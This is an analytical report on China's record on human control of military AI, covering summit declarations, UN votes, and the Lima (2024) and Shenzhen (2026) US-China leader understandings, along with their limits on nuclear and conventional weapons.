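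The nuclear clause therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless China had a different reason each time. It may have, because the new text was more practical than its predecessors. The text recommended that governments test systems before use, review the legality of new weapons, keep records that let investigators trace mistakes, and consider appointing an official responsible for military AI. It also recommended that they share information about their oversight, explore visits to one another's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The PLA is secretive and might not have welcomed the items on openness, although all of them are voluntary and the exchanges of information and visits are also subject to national security.

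Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the text on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, an adviser on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments see the case for restrictions but fear that their adversaries will not accept them.

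Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, also attribute much of the decline to the Trump administration's effect on American alliances. Countries unsure of their standing with Washington, and to a lesser extent with Beijing, find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had sent to Seoul. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) also cites the dispute over Greenland and a loss of momentum after the organisers postponed the summit. It was moved from September 2025 to February 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

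These reasons explain the low total better than they explain China's refusal. China had no alliance with the United States to protect, and it had already declined in 2024, when the United States agreed. The American absence could have made a second refusal less awkward, but that is a guess.

In an RSIS commentary, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu call endorsement a "barometer" of states' support for limits on military AI. It is a fairly crude one, because the number of endorsements rose while the text stayed the same. The total went from 35 to 40 by late February, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 states in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still without China or the United States. Some of the states that had not signed in February were probably slow to get approval at home or waiting to see who else would sign.

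Harjani and Liu were also unsurprised that the nuclear clause had disappeared, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Their argument is a good explanation of why states ignored the call for a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, which came from an expert commission the summits had set up. It is less convincing as a reason for dropping even a non-binding clause that the United States had accepted in Seoul.

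### Votes at the United Nations

China has been more cooperative when the same sponsors have taken the subject to the UN. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a General Assembly resolution on military AI and its implications for peace and security. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks but did not specify which systems to restrict. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists 22 countries as sponsors, including the United States but not China. The Assembly's First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. China was not among the countries the United Nations named as opposing it or abstaining.

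The following year the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5. China was again absent from the United Nations lists of opponents and abstainers, so it either voted yes or did not vote. A yes is much more likely in both years, given how actively China took part in what followed. The United States changed its vote from yes to no. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared a step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

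China answered the first resolution with a written submission, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. It said that people should control the "relevant weapon systems" (相关武器系统), but did not specify which systems were relevant. China also repeated its 2021 position against seeking absolute military superiority, wanted the UN to play its proper role, and favoured rules with universal participation and broad consensus. The second resolution created a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, where Shen Jian spoke for China. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices.

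This record suggests that China prefers to address military AI at the UN. Every UN member can vote in the General Assembly, whereas the hosts of a summit decide whom to invite and lead the drafting. But that preference cannot explain why China endorsed the Hague text, and the Assembly resolutions were also easier to support because they committed states to so little.

China was warier of a separate UN resolution in 2025 on human control over the systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders, including those that use AI. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. RSIS points out that all the nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained, so China again withheld its support. This is the best evidence that the breadth of the Seoul clause was part of the problem, though every other nuclear power also declined to support the resolution.

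China's government was unwilling to endorse either the Seoul or the A Coruña text as a whole, but its refusals do not show which passage it objected to. They are weak evidence that it rejects human control, which it supported in its own submission a few months after Seoul. They are even weaker evidence about the PLA. The Call to Action would not have prevented the PLA from buying the underwater swarm or the decision-support software in its published contracts, and China's refusal of the later texts did not release the PLA from any legal duty.

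## Statements by leaders and officials on human control

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had declined to endorse a broader nuclear clause in Seoul two months earlier. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before.

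The Chinese version is almost the same. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, says the leaders wanted to maintain "human control, instead of AI," over the decision. The American sentence does not mention AI, although the paragraph it appears in is about AI. Read literally, the American sentence also rules out a crude automatic trigger, such as a circuit that fires missiles when ground sensors detect a nuclear explosion. The Chinese wording probably does too, since it also specifies human control, but AI is the only alternative it names. There is no sign that the two governments meant different things.

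The White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Xinhua's two-sentence report leaves this out. The omission matters little because the wording is so broad that almost any military could apply it to its own conduct.

### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and focused on military applications, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, but China sent political and foreign policy officials.

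The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the United States approached them as a matter of national security and risk management, while China saw them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, like earlier talks on climate. This difference may help explain why the talks eventually produced a single principle with no technical detail. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the outcomes of the dialogue "modest".

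The principle predates the talks. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Seoul text repeated this wording almost exactly. The Lima sentence has no equivalent of "informing and executing", so China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without committing to human control over the actions that inform or execute it.

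GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted all nuclear arms talks for months before Lima. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a journalist asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether China's position had changed since Seoul. Sullivan would not speak for China and said only that the two governments had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

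### How far the Lima sentence reaches

The Lima sentence mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Warning systems and target planning come before that decision, and communications and delivery systems come after it.

The literal wording does not cover early-warning programs or software that recommends targets. If a program mistakes satellites for thirty incoming missiles, and a leader with ten minutes to respond orders a counterattack, a human has still made the decision. The wording could cover early warning indirectly if "control" requires that the leader be able to check the warning. But neither government defined the term, so neither could hold the other to that reading.

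The sentence mostly doesn't cover delivery systems either. It allows a missile to steer itself after a human has ordered the launch. It would not allow an uncrewed aircraft to determine on its own whether to drop a nuclear bomb, because that is a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

Only the appeal for prudence applies to conventional weapons. The sentence on human control therefore does not cover most of the weapons in the UN talks, including a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself.

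The readouts describe no way to verify the agreement either. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether an officer or a program approves an order, and a government could change its software without outsiders noticing. Sullivan described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that prevent mistakes and miscalculation, as distinct from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

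### What the agreement was worth

Sullivan made the main case for the agreement. He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He argued that a simple proposition was a good place to start and that the governments could build on it. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identified the sentence on nuclear weapons as the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's.

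Sullivan's remarks are also much of the evidence that the agreement changed little. If neither government was planning to automate the decision, both could promise not to without changing their plans. He added that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps", and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

China gave up little by endorsing human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it easier to believe that it meant what it said. Xi would gain nothing from a machine that could start a nuclear war without him. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant in Brookings' unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security, said the talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. Control over the nuclear decision is about as clear a mutual interest as the two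 governments have. Early warning would be a harder test, because faster software might give one side an advantage it did not want to give up.

### The defence ministry's remarks of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, a reporter asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about American military AI. According to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), the reporter said that the US Department of War had reportedly demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

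The ministry published the answer in Chinese and English as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, but the versions differ. In English, Jiang called for "human primacy" and added that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text contains only the first demand, in the phrase 由人主导, roughly "led by people". This is looser than control, since a commander can lead an operation in which drones pick their own targets. The difference probably does not reflect a change of policy, because China's Chinese-language submission to the UN already included the clause on weapon systems. Neither that submission nor the English answer defines "relevant".

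Jiang also warned against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and against giving algorithms power over life and death. The first warning extends to software that only advises commanders, which the Lima sentence does not cover. But he did not say how much influence would be excessive. He was also criticising the United States, and did not announce any rule binding the PLA.

### A channel for AI incidents

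The official talks that began in Geneva had lapsed by then. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them recalled that the team did not seem "particularly interested". The article attributes the change of mind in 2026 to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. After Trump visited Beijing that May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to the official website gov.cn.

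Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a more concrete result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two items but said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

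The governments have not made clear what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was uncertain which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Such incidents could include an escaped model or a large cyberattack. They might also include a military drone straying across a border, but the announcement leaves this unclear.

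A channel of this kind could help in a crisis if it let one government tell the other that a strike or intrusion had been a malfunction, and the other believed it, though it does not restrict any weapon. Godek and Elmgren had recommended something similar in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They argued that such arrangements survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

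In a separate military item on the September list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua does not connect the memorandum with AI, but it may be more useful than the AI channel if an autonomous weapon causes an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

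### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. His words appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He gave more than one version of what they had agreed:

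- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

The first version is far broader than the other two. An autonomous drone attack on one tank involves a military decision, but few people would call it a major military operation. If the first version is accurate, the understanding covers most of the weapons in the UN talks. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

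"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because an officer who watches a screen is involved in an attack even if there is no time to stop it.

The Chinese accounts confirm none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In that account, he said nothing about weapons or military operations. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, gave a fuller account in Chinese for Xinhua, including Trump's wish for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), but they did not mention military AI either.

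Neither Chinese report mentions a joint text. Bessent named no document, though his phrase "when it says that both sides agree" might refer to one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) summarises an NBC interview in which he said he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The American statement at that week's Review Conference about the presidents' discussion makes it more likely that autonomous weapons came up, but it is another American account and cannot establish what Xi accepted.

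| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Published accounts from both sides | Bessent's interview |
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered, as a major military operation |
| Early warning and targeting advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Large conventional attack | Not covered | Covered |
| One drone attacking one tank | Not covered | Covered only in the broadest version |
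| Verification | None | None announced |

The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the Lima sentence but much less certain. China can hardly deny the Lima sentence, because its own state news agency published it, but it could dispute Bessent's account without contradicting its reports of the meeting. Xi's general remark is compatible with Bessent's account. However, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi had already said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, so the remark is not evidence of a new military commitment.

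Bessent had a reason to present the meeting favourably, having called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes an earlier speech, on 10 November, in which he hoped that the new dialogue would let the two countries exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The military understanding may therefore have grown out of real preparatory work, and Bessent may have stated it more definitely than the leaders did.

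Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 5 December, the main unresolved issue appeared to be trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires in January. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which would be an obvious place to record the military understanding. The Chinese reports do not say whether the plan will cover AI.
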